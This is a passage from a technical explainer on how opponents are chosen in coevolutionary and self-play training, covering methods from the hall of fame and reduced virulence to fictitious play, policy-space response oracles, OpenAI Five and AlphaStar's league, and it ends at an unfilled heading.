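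One remedy for focusing is *Pareto coevolution*, which treats each opponent as a separate objective instead of adding up wins. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and the algorithm discards only dominated players. A player that improves in one skill therefore can't displace a player that is better at another, as long as at least one opponent reveals the difference. Noble reports that he and Watson evolved stronger Texas hold'em poker strategies with this method than with a standard coevolutionary algorithm. Cartlidge notes that the set of undominated players can grow very large, and that it isn't obvious which of them to use at the end.

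### The hall of fame

Other researchers tried to prevent forgetting by keeping old opponents. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994, tested each one against the best opponent of the previous generation. Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi, working with robots, extended this to the previous ten generations. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the *hall of fame*, which keeps the best individual from every generation. New individuals play a sample of these champions as well as current rivals, so losing an old skill lowers their fitness. Cartlidge credits the method with better results in several domains. The pools of past opponents later used to train neural networks work on the same principle.

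The hall of fame keeps growing while the current population stays the same size. If an individual draws its opponents with equal probability from a pool of 25 current rivals and one champion from each past generation, then after 475 generations only about 5% of its opponents are current. Coevolution is then almost the same as ordinary evolution against a fixed test.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) report in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that Nolfi and Floreano saw the drawback of using an archive of past opponents in predator and prey robots. Robots that evolved against the whole archive got steadily better at beating old opponents, but they were less effective than robots that evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi suggest that such an archive may contain few distinct opponents, and that agents overfit to them.

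### Fitness sharing and reduced virulence

*Fitness sharing* changes the rewards instead of the opponents. Goldberg and Richardson first proposed it in 1987 for ordinary evolution, with genetically similar individuals sharing their fitness. Rosin and Belew introduced a version for coevolution, called competitive fitness sharing, in which each opponent is worth one point, split equally among those that beat it. If nine networks sort list A and only one sorts list B, each of the nine gets a ninth of a point and the one that sorts list B gets a whole point, so rare skills are more likely to survive.

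*Reduced virulence*, which Cartlidge developed with Seth Bullock, is aimed at disengagement. The name comes from biology, where a parasite that kills too many hosts can run out of places to live. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, give the formula for a parasite's fitness:

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v².

Here x is the parasite's score against hosts, from 0 to 1, and v is its virulence, from 0.5 to 1. Fitness is highest when x equals v. With v = 1, a parasite that beats every host does best, as in ordinary coevolution. With v = 0.75, that parasite gets a fitness of 0.89, the same as one that wins half its contests, while one that wins three quarters gets 1. Beatable parasites then leave more offspring, so the hosts still have a signal to learn from.

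Cartlidge tested this in the single-number game. Each player was a string of 100 binary digits, and its number was the count of ones. The parasites had a built-in advantage, since 90% of their mutated digits became ones, compared with 50% of the hosts'. In typical runs with v = 1, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. With v = 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged throughout. Lowering v after the populations had disengaged had no effect.

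Weaker opponents also slowed progress when there was no risk of disengagement. In a version where players met opponents from their own population, so that neither side could outclass the other, average quality reached 99% of the maximum with v = 1, 95% with v = 0.75, and 75% with v = 0.5.

Cartlidge also tried random opponents that did not evolve. Most were far too strong or far too weak to distinguish one host from another, and the hosts reached only about 60 ones. Coevolving hosts did much better while engaged, but drifted back to about 50 when disengaged. A poor but steady mix of opponents can therefore be better than coevolving opponents that no longer distinguish between hosts.

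Fitness sharing and reduced virulence had different effects in a second game, based on coin tosses. A parasite's genes set its chance of tossing heads, and a host could specialise in heads or tails, or prepare for both. In typical runs with neither remedy, the hosts swung back and forth between the two specialities. Fitness sharing alone stopped the swings, but the hosts split into two groups, each extremely vulnerable to the other result. The population won about half its contests, although no single host was robust. Reduced virulence alone (v = 0.5) turned individual hosts into generalists. A diverse population therefore may not contain a robust individual, which matters if a developer intends to use only one agent from it.

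Reduced virulence requires someone to choose v before the run, but the right value depends on how large one side's advantage is, and that advantage can change. Later methods adjust v automatically, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's substitution method doesn't use v. When the gap between the populations widens, the best members of the weaker population replace its worst, and the worst members of the stronger population replace its best. In the single-number game, the method found solutions about as well as other methods and kept the populations better engaged.

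### The generalist algorithm

Simione and Nolfi's *generalist algorithm* removes "opportunistic" changes, which help an agent against its current training opponents but make it worse against others. They evolved 80 simulated predator robots that tried to catch prey quickly and 80 prey robots that tried to avoid capture.

In each phase, ten predators evolve for 100 generations against ten prey. The algorithm chooses strong prey that differ in which predators can catch them. At the end of the phase, it ranks the ten evolved predators and the original 80 by their results against all 80 prey, including the 70 that took no part in the phase, and keeps the best 80. The prey evolve in the same way when the two populations swap roles.

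After 150,000 generations, predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own time and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. In a control version without a separate validation step, all agents evolved against all 80 opponents and made no significant progress against old or future opponents. A simplified version kept the validation step but chose the prey with the best average scores, regardless of variety, and ranked predators by their plain average. It made progress, but its final robots were weaker than those of the full algorithm.

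The control result suggests that meeting many current opponents isn't enough for lasting progress. But the two versions also differed in how many robots evolved at once, so the result doesn't prove that validation made the difference. The 70 validation prey were not strictly held out, since they could be selected for training in a later phase.

Matches between separate runs are a stricter test, because the robots had not evolved against each other. Robots evolved with the full algorithm did significantly better against opponents from the control runs than against opponents also evolved with the full algorithm. This was true for both predators and prey, though each version had only five runs.

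### Core War in 2026

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, return to using the full archive. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's character who must keep running to stay in the same place, an image biologists use for species that keep adapting because their rivals do. The researchers used large language models to evolve warriors, the programs that compete in the game Core War. Warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash, and the last one running wins. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can alter its own instructions or those of its opponents.

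Later warriors trained against all the earlier ones. Warriors from separate runs became generally robust and behaved increasingly alike. This is a better outcome than Nolfi and Floreano had when they used a full archive with robots. The studies differ in both the game and the way new candidates arise, so it isn't clear which difference explains the improvement. A language model, having learned from existing code, may propose more varied and useful changes than random mutation does. Here the language model designs the competitors, whereas other researchers have trained language models to be the competitors.

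The similarity between runs makes it harder to check how robust the warriors are. Simione and Nolfi could test robots from one run against unfamiliar opponents from another. If separate runs of warriors arrive at the same style of play, this test is less demanding, because there may be no warrior that has learned to exploit a weakness they all share.

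## Training neural networks against past opponents, from 2015

A hall of fame makes evolving programs keep beating old champions, but it doesn't specify how often the programs should face those champions. Developers of neural networks had the same question when they began training agents by self-play on poker, wrestling and video games. One answer was *fictitious play*, a method for solving games that George W. Brown published in 1951. Each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the other player has done so far.

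### Answering the average

Each player keeps a running average of the other's moves. Berger (2007), in *Brown’s Original Fictitious Play*, gives the update as

x(t+1) = t/(t+1) × x(t) + 1/(t+1) × (the newest move),

where x(t) holds the share of each move in the first t rounds. The second move makes up half of the average at the time, but the hundredth makes up only a hundredth of it.

This damping deals with the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose both players start with rock, score +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and keep their present move when another is equally good. They then always make the same moves, so one record covers both. Paper beats the opening rock, so both play it for three rounds, until the record holds enough paper to make scissors better. Scissors then lasts six rounds, rock nine and paper twelve, and the runs keep growing by three rounds each time.

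| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Ideal opponent's gain per round against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 109 | 28 | 36 | 45 | 0.08 |

The players still cycle from rock to paper to scissors, but each run makes up a smaller share of the record, so their average play approaches one third of each move. Progress is slow, since halving the ideal opponent's gain takes about four times as many rounds.

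The newest move is always plain rock, paper or scissors, so it stays as easy to beat as ever, and only the average of the moves so far becomes safe. A developer who trains an agent against its past versions and deploys only the newest one therefore can't rely on this result.

Ordinary self-play against the current policy also plays each move a third of the time over the long run, but only because a win counts the same with every move. If a win with rock counted double, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Fictitious play would approach that mix, while ordinary self-play would still cycle through the moves and play each a third of the time.

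Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which they never settle. Berger points out that Brown's players took turns updating their averages, whereas in modern textbooks both update at once. The order can matter when players want to coordinate. If two friends start in different cafés and each goes next to where the other was, they miss each other again. If they take turns, the second friend already knows where the first is.

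### A neural version for poker

Poker has hidden cards and many successive decisions, so a program can't look up the best response to an average opponent. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) replaced the exact calculations with learning from sampled games. An agent learns its best response by reinforcement learning and its own average behaviour by supervised learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) used a neural network for each task, a method called *neural fictitious self-play*.

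The best-response network learns from a memory of recent play. The average network learns to imitate the moves the best-response network has made throughout training. At the start of each game, the agent picks the best-response network with a probability of 10% and the average network otherwise. If it always used the average network, it would have no new best-response moves to imitate. Its opponents do the same, so it mostly plays against the average of their past play. The method doesn't need a pool of stored opponents, because each agent's average network summarizes its history.

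Heinrich and Silver stored the agent's own moves using reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of moves and gives every past move the same chance of being among them. When they kept only the most recent moves instead, learning diverged in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. This change both shortened the agent's memory of its own play and made its opponents play in a more recent style.

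Heinrich and Silver also compared neural fictitious self-play with DQN, a standard algorithm for single-agent problems, by raising the share of play that used an agent's newest best response from 10% to 100%. They tried twelve combinations of settings and kept the best, but DQN's policy remained highly exploitable, and its average over time did not approach equilibrium either. Neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the exact version of fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 passes through the whole game. Heinrich and Silver attribute DQN's failure to its training data, which they say covered a narrow set of situations and could change abruptly. This is plausible, but the experiment measured exploitability, not the spread of situations.

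In limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the agent lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of it per hand. The agent came close to programs that relied on extensive expert knowledge.

### Simulated wrestlers

Many developers chose a simpler method, the opponent pool. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated four-legged "ants" and two-legged "humanoids" in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks.

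The researchers ran into two problems. When ants raced each other and trained only against the latest opponent, one got ahead early and the other never recovered, much like the disengagement that Cartlidge studied. After very long training, agents also overfitted to their partner, doing well against the kind of opponent they knew and badly against others, such as agents from a run with different random starting values. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, described these policies as "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents".

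To find out how far back an agent should look, Bansal and colleagues drew the opponent's age from the range

Uniform(δv, v),

where v is the number of the latest training iteration and δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the agent meets only the latest opponent, and with δ = 0 it meets every past version equally often. With δ = 0.5 it meets versions from the second half of training so far. At iteration 1,000 that means the last 500 iterations, and at iteration 4,000 the last 2,000, so the clumsiest early versions gradually drop out.

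For each body type, they trained one sumo wrestler at each of four values of δ. They then matched these four against each other at 30 points in training, playing 800 games for each result. The table gives each wrestler's average result against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
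| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against older opponents helped, but how far back it was best to go depended on the wrestler's body. The humanoid that trained on its whole history lost about as often as the one that trained only on the latest opponent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and teaches its opponent nothing, while an untrained ant flailing in a small ring is still hard to beat. Each setting had only one wrestler, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. Luck is less likely to explain the result for the humanoid with δ = 0.5, which won 73% of its games against the whole-history humanoid and lost 16%.

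Training several agents together was another remedy. Bansal and colleagues trained three policies against one another and past versions, and three more separately by self-play. They then had the best policy from each group compete. The jointly trained humanoid won significantly more often, but the two ants were about equal, perhaps because ants from different runs behave much alike. Both groups had three policies, so the humanoid's advantage didn't come from having more candidates to choose from.

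They also found that in the penalty game, a kicker that always trained with the ball in the same place overfitted to that place. But when the ball and the players started in widely varying positions from the outset, the agents never learned to kick. Starting with a little variation and slowly adding more solved both problems. This gradual schedule also gave the kicker more easy positions in total, so the schedules differed in content as well as order. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) conclude from a brief survey in *MatrixWorld* that researchers agree more about how to avoid cycles (by continuing to test agents against past policies) than about the best order of difficulty.

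### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, and δ sets a simple cut-off. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) instead calculate the weights from the results of games between stored policies. Their iterative algorithm is called *policy-space response oracles*, where an oracle is a procedure that returns a good response to a given mix of opponents.

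1. Give each player one policy that moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to work out a *meta-strategy*, which gives each stored policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policy to the store and return to step 2.

The stored opponents don't change during step 4, so any single-agent learning method works there. The kind of training depends on the rule in step 3. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest stored policy, each new policy learns to beat its predecessor. If it weights all stored policies equally, the algorithm is fictitious play. If it picks a Nash equilibrium of the table, the algorithm is *double oracle*, an earlier method for two-player games.

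Rock-paper-scissors shows the appeal of double oracle. Suppose the store starts with rock. The best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next policy added is scissors. Once the store holds all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further policy can beat it. Double oracle needs only three policies, while fictitious play is still slightly exploitable after 109 rounds. But Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle may have to list every strategy in the worst case, and it does so here, since the game has only three moves.

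In the same run, rock had a probability of zero when the algorithm trained scissors, so scissors got no practice against the one move that beats it. In a larger game, a new policy can likewise get no practice in situations that the current equilibrium avoids. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave each stored policy a minimum probability of γ/(K+1), where K+1 is the number of policies and γ is a constant. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, each one appears in at least 4% of games. Of the values they tried in Leduc poker, 0.4 kept exploitability lowest and 0.1 did best against fixed opponents.

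They also compared their method with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. Their agents' exploitability fell faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Against fixed players, including one that moved at random, their agents won more than neural fictitious self-play did. They suggest that their agents had learned to recognise and punish flaws, while neural fictitious self-play had learned a safer strategy that punished them less. So whether an agent counts as robust depends partly on whether the developer wants it to lose little to an ideal opponent or to win a lot from ordinary ones.

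The full algorithm requires a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch, and with n players and K policies each, the table has Kⁿ entries. Lanctot and colleagues built a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies, called levels, at the same time. Each level is trained against a mix of policies at its own level and below. Researchers are still developing variants, including those in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Since 2018, other developers have used a simpler rule that weights each opponent by the agent's win rate against it.

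### Pairing agents from separate runs

Lanctot and colleagues also devised a test of how far agents depend on the partner they trained with, called *joint-policy correlation*. They repeated the same training several times and changed only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. Each run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and arranged the scores in a grid. Pairs that had trained together lie on the diagonal, and pairs of strangers fill the rest. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the loss is

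(D − O) / D.

In a laser tag game on a small map, agents that had learned independently scored 30.44 with their training partner and 20.03 with one they had not trained with, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where agents could see less of the playing area, the loss was 71.7%. In each comparison, all the agents had trained in the same way on the same map, so the unfamiliar partners differed only in what they had happened to learn.

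With ten levels of the faster algorithm, the loss fell to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the largest. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

Each score is the sum of both players' points, and players lose no points when tagged. A lower total could therefore mean that agents that haven't trained together aim worse at each other or that they dodge better. The test shows how closely two agents have adapted to each other, but it doesn't show which of them would beat an outsider.

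The loss almost vanished in two other games, at 0.3% when agents collected apples and could not tag each other, and 2.2% when each had to walk to a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the agents did not need to coordinate in these games. In the Minecraft results in *PillagerBench*, self-play similarly did harm only where the other team's strategy mattered.

The agents in these tests played the whole mix of levels. Playing only the top level raised the loss from 5.5% to 14.7% on the small map, as the theory of fictitious play would suggest, but lowered it from 15.0% to 11.8% on the largest. In both cases, agents playing only the top level still did much better with strangers than agents that had learned independently, so training against a good mix of opponents can help even when only a single policy is deployed.

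### Strategies that no past version had used

A pool of past versions contains only strategies the agent has already played. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) encountered this limit in a fighting game where players try to knock each other off a stage.

Two learning algorithms first trained against the game's built-in opponent. They did about equally well but learned different styles. One attacked and counter-attacked much like people do. The other consistently learned to stand at the edge and take a hit, so that the opponent would carry itself off the stage with its next attack. Both faced the same opponent, so the difference came from the learner. Neither agent would have challenged even a low-level competitive player.

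Firoiu and colleagues then trained a network against old versions of itself for two weeks and took it to two tournaments. It scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of ten ranked professionals, the highest ranked 16th. Its reaction time of 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people, must have helped. But one player found that when they crouched at the edge of the stage, the network did not attack and eventually fell off the other side.

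Firoiu and colleagues suggest that no old copy had played this way, so the network had never had to deal with it. They next trained six networks against each other, each playing a different character. These did not show the strange behaviour, and networks that later trained against the six found no similar trick. This supports their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the new networks also played different characters, and the later networks may have missed a trick that existed.

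In the air hockey study, the agent trained only against the competition organisers' baseline beat it by about 14 goals a match but lost to the self-play agent by about the same margin. The self-play agent beat the baseline by only 6.1 to 0.2, so a developer who tested the two agents against the baseline alone would have picked the wrong one. The self-play agent beat both of the other players, so the three do not form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. This fits Bucci and Pollack's argument that an agent can neglect skills even where no cycle exists.

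In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the self-play pool held at most 25 opponents, and each episode used one of them at random. Every 1,000 episodes a new copy of the agent joined, replacing a random member once the pool was full. Each member thus had a 96% chance of surviving a replacement and about a 50% chance of surviving 17. The size limit keeps current opponents from becoming rare, as they do in an ever-growing hall of fame, but the agent eventually stops facing nearly all its early opponents, and even the baseline could drop out.

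The final agent's pool of opponents started with the baseline and eight saved copies of each of three earlier agents. One earlier agent had received rewards that encouraged risky attacks, another had received no reward for scoring goals and so concentrated on defence, and the third was in between. The new agent could therefore practise against styles that its own earlier versions might never have developed.

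### Territory Paint Wars

In Singh's game *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents compete to paint tiles, and whoever holds more after 250 steps wins. They start at mirrored positions and act at the same time. An agent's win rate against a random player collapsed while its self-play score stayed level.

Singh's first agent won only 26.8% of its games against a random player after 84,000 episodes, mainly because of faulty code. For example, the program gave a bonus for all locked tiles at every step instead of once for each new lock, which outweighed every other reward. The collapse to 21.6% came only after Singh had corrected five such errors. Two random players would each win about half their games, so the agent had become much worse than an untrained one.

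When Singh mixed the random player into 20% of episodes, the win rates of the ten runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. Their average of 77.1% is close to the 73.5% that the original agent had reached by episode 8,000, before its decline, so the mixing may have done more to preserve skill than to improve it. Stopping the original agent's training at episode 8,000 might have worked almost as well, but only a test against an outside opponent would have shown when to stop.

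The study compares ten runs with mixing to a single run without it. Singh reports a very small p-value for the difference, but the calculation treats the single run's 21.6% as a fixed number and ignores how much other runs without mixing might vary. That result is far below the worst of the ten, so luck is not the most likely explanation. Still, one run isn't enough to estimate how often training without mixing collapses, and results from one small game are weak evidence about larger games.

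The only outside test was a random player, which is a weak opponent and was also part of the repaired agents' training. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, show how weak such a test can be in the card game gin rummy. Their agents beat a random player in more than 99% of games, but a rule-based expert kept out of training beat every one of those agents, winning 70% to 99% of games. Kelidari and colleagues did use the expert to choose which saved version of an agent to keep, but that would have made the agents look better. An agent that wins 77.1% of its games against a random player could therefore still be easy to beat.

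Singh's other experiments suggest that the choice of opponents was only part of the problem. Singh took the repaired program, kept the random player as the opponent in about 20% of training episodes, and removed one other correction at a time, running each version once. Without the method for crediting moves with later rewards, the agent won 9.6% of its games against the random player. Without the step that scales the network's inputs to the same range, it won 12.6%, even though it was winning 97% to 100% of recent training games by episode 8,400. Singh calls the second result a faster form of the same overfitting, but such a lopsided training score looks more like disengagement.

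## Rules for choosing the next opponent, from 2018

From 2018, the developers of two game-playing systems, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, chose opponents by how well the agent did against each one, which neither fictitious play nor Bansal and colleagues' cut-off by age takes into account. They wanted to spend fewer games on opponents the agent already beat, but they risked noticing too late if the agent could no longer beat them.

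### OpenAI Five's quality scores

In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule for choosing the past versions that OpenAI Five met in 20% of its training games. Each version i has a quality score q_i, and the system picks it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the current agent beats it, its score becomes

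q_i − 0.01/(N p_i),

where N is the number of stored versions. If the past version wins, its score stays the same. Every ten iterations, the system adds the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

Dividing by p_i compensates for the system picking some versions less often. In a pool of 100, a version with an average share of 1% loses 0.01 points from its score per defeat, which lowers its odds of selection by about 1%. A version with a share of 0.01% loses a whole point, which lowers its odds by 63%. But it plays only a hundredth as often, so both scores fall at the same average speed if the agent wins the same fraction of its games against each version.

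Because scores never rise, an old version that the agent has forgotten how to beat regains its share of games only as the other scores fall. If its score is 5 points below all the others, the system is about 150 times less likely to pick it than any one of them. If the agent wins half its games against the others, each of their scores falls by 0.00005 points per pool game on average, and the gap takes about 100,000 such games to close. A larger pool takes proportionately longer. Training had passed iteration 220,000 by April 2019, enough to fill a pool with 22,000 versions if the system deleted none. The rule therefore gives the agent too few games against versions it beat long ago, even after it can no longer beat them.

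The researchers plotted the probability of choosing each past version at several points in early training. While the agent was improving quickly, the probability fell steeply with age, so it mostly met recent versions. Later the distribution covered many more past versions, which the researchers took as a sign that progress had slowed. The formula may explain part of the change, because scores fall more slowly as N grows, so old versions in a larger pool stay likely to be chosen for longer even if the agent beats them just as often. The paper compares runs with different batch sizes, rewards and numbers of heroes, but not with different shares of past opponents, so it doesn't show how much the 20% share helped.

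### Ten wins in a row

OpenAI (2019) announced a four-day public event called the Arena, saying it wanted to find out whether clever strategies could beat OpenAI Five. It already knew they could beat its earlier bot for one-against-one games. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. OpenAI reported a win rate of 99.4%, which counts 3,140 games that the human players abandoned as wins. Without those games the rate is 99.0%.

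One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. That is nearly a quarter of all its defeats, far too many to be luck. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team's players advanced along separate lanes and avoided team fights. They killed the enemy's computer-controlled soldiers, or "creeps", before these could reach their base, because buildings are much harder to damage without creeps nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and bought items that damage buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient once it was exposed. The agent did not learn during the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

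Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said publicly that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots. The ten wins are consistent with this, because the winning strategy took skill. The players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held the game's top rank.

The training opponents may explain the weakness. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and early in training it fell behind when the enemy avoided fights. Its copies fought the same way, so self-play would have given it little practice against a team that refused to fight. A hand-written script also chose each hero's items, with random changes during training, so few training opponents would have combined invisibility and building damage as part of a plan. Nobody tested this explanation. Brockman blamed some of the weakness on the scripted components,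 which training could not change, but considered invisibility learnable.

The project also produced a hint that order matters. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. With about a fifth of the computation, it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But Rerun's skill declined when its heroes began to use Divine Rapier, an item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. It kept improving when the item was banned. The original agent had encountered the item only after the researchers made teammates share rewards fully, and the researchers suspect that this order protected it. They did not report a run that changed only the order.

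### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank for human players, with all three. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it in a *league*, a population of agents with different jobs (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). The twelve learning agents started from policies that imitated human games. Frozen copies of them joined the league during training, and after 44 days it held almost 900 players.

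| Agents | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past exploiters and past main agents they can no longer beat | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or past ones as easier practice | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After a quarter of saved copies, on average |

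DeepMind intended only the main agents for use. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, much like attackers trained against a frozen agent, except that the main agents are still learning and can respond. The league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. An exploiter's strategy can lose to most opponents and still be useful if it exposes a fault. Returning exploiters to the imitation policy restarts their search, which encourages variety.

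Most of the past opponents come from *prioritised sampling*, which Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play. The system picks a frozen opponent with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is the agent's win rate against it. The usual choice is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for larger p. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Vinyals and colleagues introduced this alternative because an agent can waste games on opponents that are much too strong.

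### Three opponents, worked through

Suppose the pool holds three opponents, which the agent beats in 95%, 50% and 10% of games.

| Rule | Share for 95% opponent | Share for 50% opponent | Share for 10% opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.2% | 23.5% | 76.2% |
| x(1 − x) | 12.3% | 64.5% | 23.2% |
| (1 − x)² for 90% of games, equal shares for 10% | 3.5% | 24.5% | 71.9% |

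Under (1 − x)², the agent plays the beaten opponent about once in 425 games. If it forgets how to beat that opponent, the recorded win rate stays at 95% until new games between them bring it down. Ten such games are barely enough to notice a fall to 50%, and the agent would have to play about 4,250 games to get them, compared with about 80 under x(1 − x).

If the recorded win rate reaches 100%, both rules give the opponent no games. A system that updates its records only from training games would then never detect that the agent had forgotten how to beat that opponent. This is a good reason to add a uniform share, which gives every opponent some games whatever its record. If the system shares out 10% of the games equally, the agent plays the beaten opponent in the example about once in 28 games. The minimum probability that Lanctot and colleagues gave each stored policy has a similar effect.

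As the pool grows, each player gets a smaller part of the uniform share. In a league of 900 players, a 10% share gives each player one game in 9,000. The problem is smaller if many players use the same threat type, because the agent then meets that type far more often than it meets any one player.

AlphaStar had other safeguards. Separate evaluation games kept the win rates up to date, so the system could detect forgetting without waiting for a training game. It could then use the 15% of main agents' games reserved for old exploiters and for past main agents that the current ones could no longer beat. The scale of training also helped, because each learning agent had 16,000 games running at once. If half of those followed the (1 − x)² rule, an opponent chosen for one in 425 of that half would be playing in about 19 games at any moment.

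The x(1 − x) rule neglects a different group, the opponents that nearly always win. An opponent that the agent beats once in 100 games gets the same small weight as one that it beats 99 times, so the agent gets very little practice against a new strategy that nearly always defeats it. The (1 − x)² rule gives such an opponent the most games, but an agent that loses nearly all of them may learn little from them. Equal shares avoid both extremes, but the agent then plays many games against opponents that are far too weak, and a rare exploiter gets no more games than each of those opponents.

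### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They measured strength with an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and forgetting with the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Main agent's opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
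|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Newest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half newest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Prioritised sampling produced a stronger agent than giving each opponent an equal share of the games. On this rating scale, a lead of 130 points means winning about 58% of games. Prioritised sampling made almost no difference to forgetting, which suggests that it mainly helped by using the games more efficiently.

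Training against past opponents greatly reduced forgetting. When the agent trained only against its newest version, at least one past version typically beat it more than half the time. Adding prioritised past opponents raised its lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71%. Its rating rose by only 21 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of games, so ratings alone showed little of the benefit of keeping old opponents.

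Exploiters raised the rating more. Main exploiters raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An agent rated 1,824 should beat one rated 1,540 in about 67% of games. However, the test agents included early main agents and league exploiters from the full league, so the test may have favoured agents trained in a similar way.

Training exploiters also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaStar's three types of agent greatly increase the amount needed, and the experiment doesn't show whether the main agent could have used that computation better by itself. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the league for another StarCraft II system, in which a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. The researchers switched to a design that continually adds opponents about as strong as the main agent.

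Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 held-out opponents, each to follow a chosen strategy, such as building flying units early. AlphaStar's main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as their training went on. The main exploiters also became less successful over time. Both results suggest that the main agents had become more robust, but the first is stronger evidence because the held-out opponents came from outside the league.

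A sampling rule can only choose among existing opponents, and much of the variety in the league came from human games. An agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used them in every way the researchers tried. The researchers explain that an agent skilled with ground units does worse when it first builds air units because it doesn't yet know how to use them, so trial and error is very unlikely to lead it to a good air strategy. Human games gave the agents strategies like this to start from, which the league could then test against each other.

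AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, and the researchers say these games don't directly measure how well people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI Five's human opponents knew they were playing it and could reuse a strategy that worked, which is how one team won ten times.

### Ratings, cycles and the spinning top

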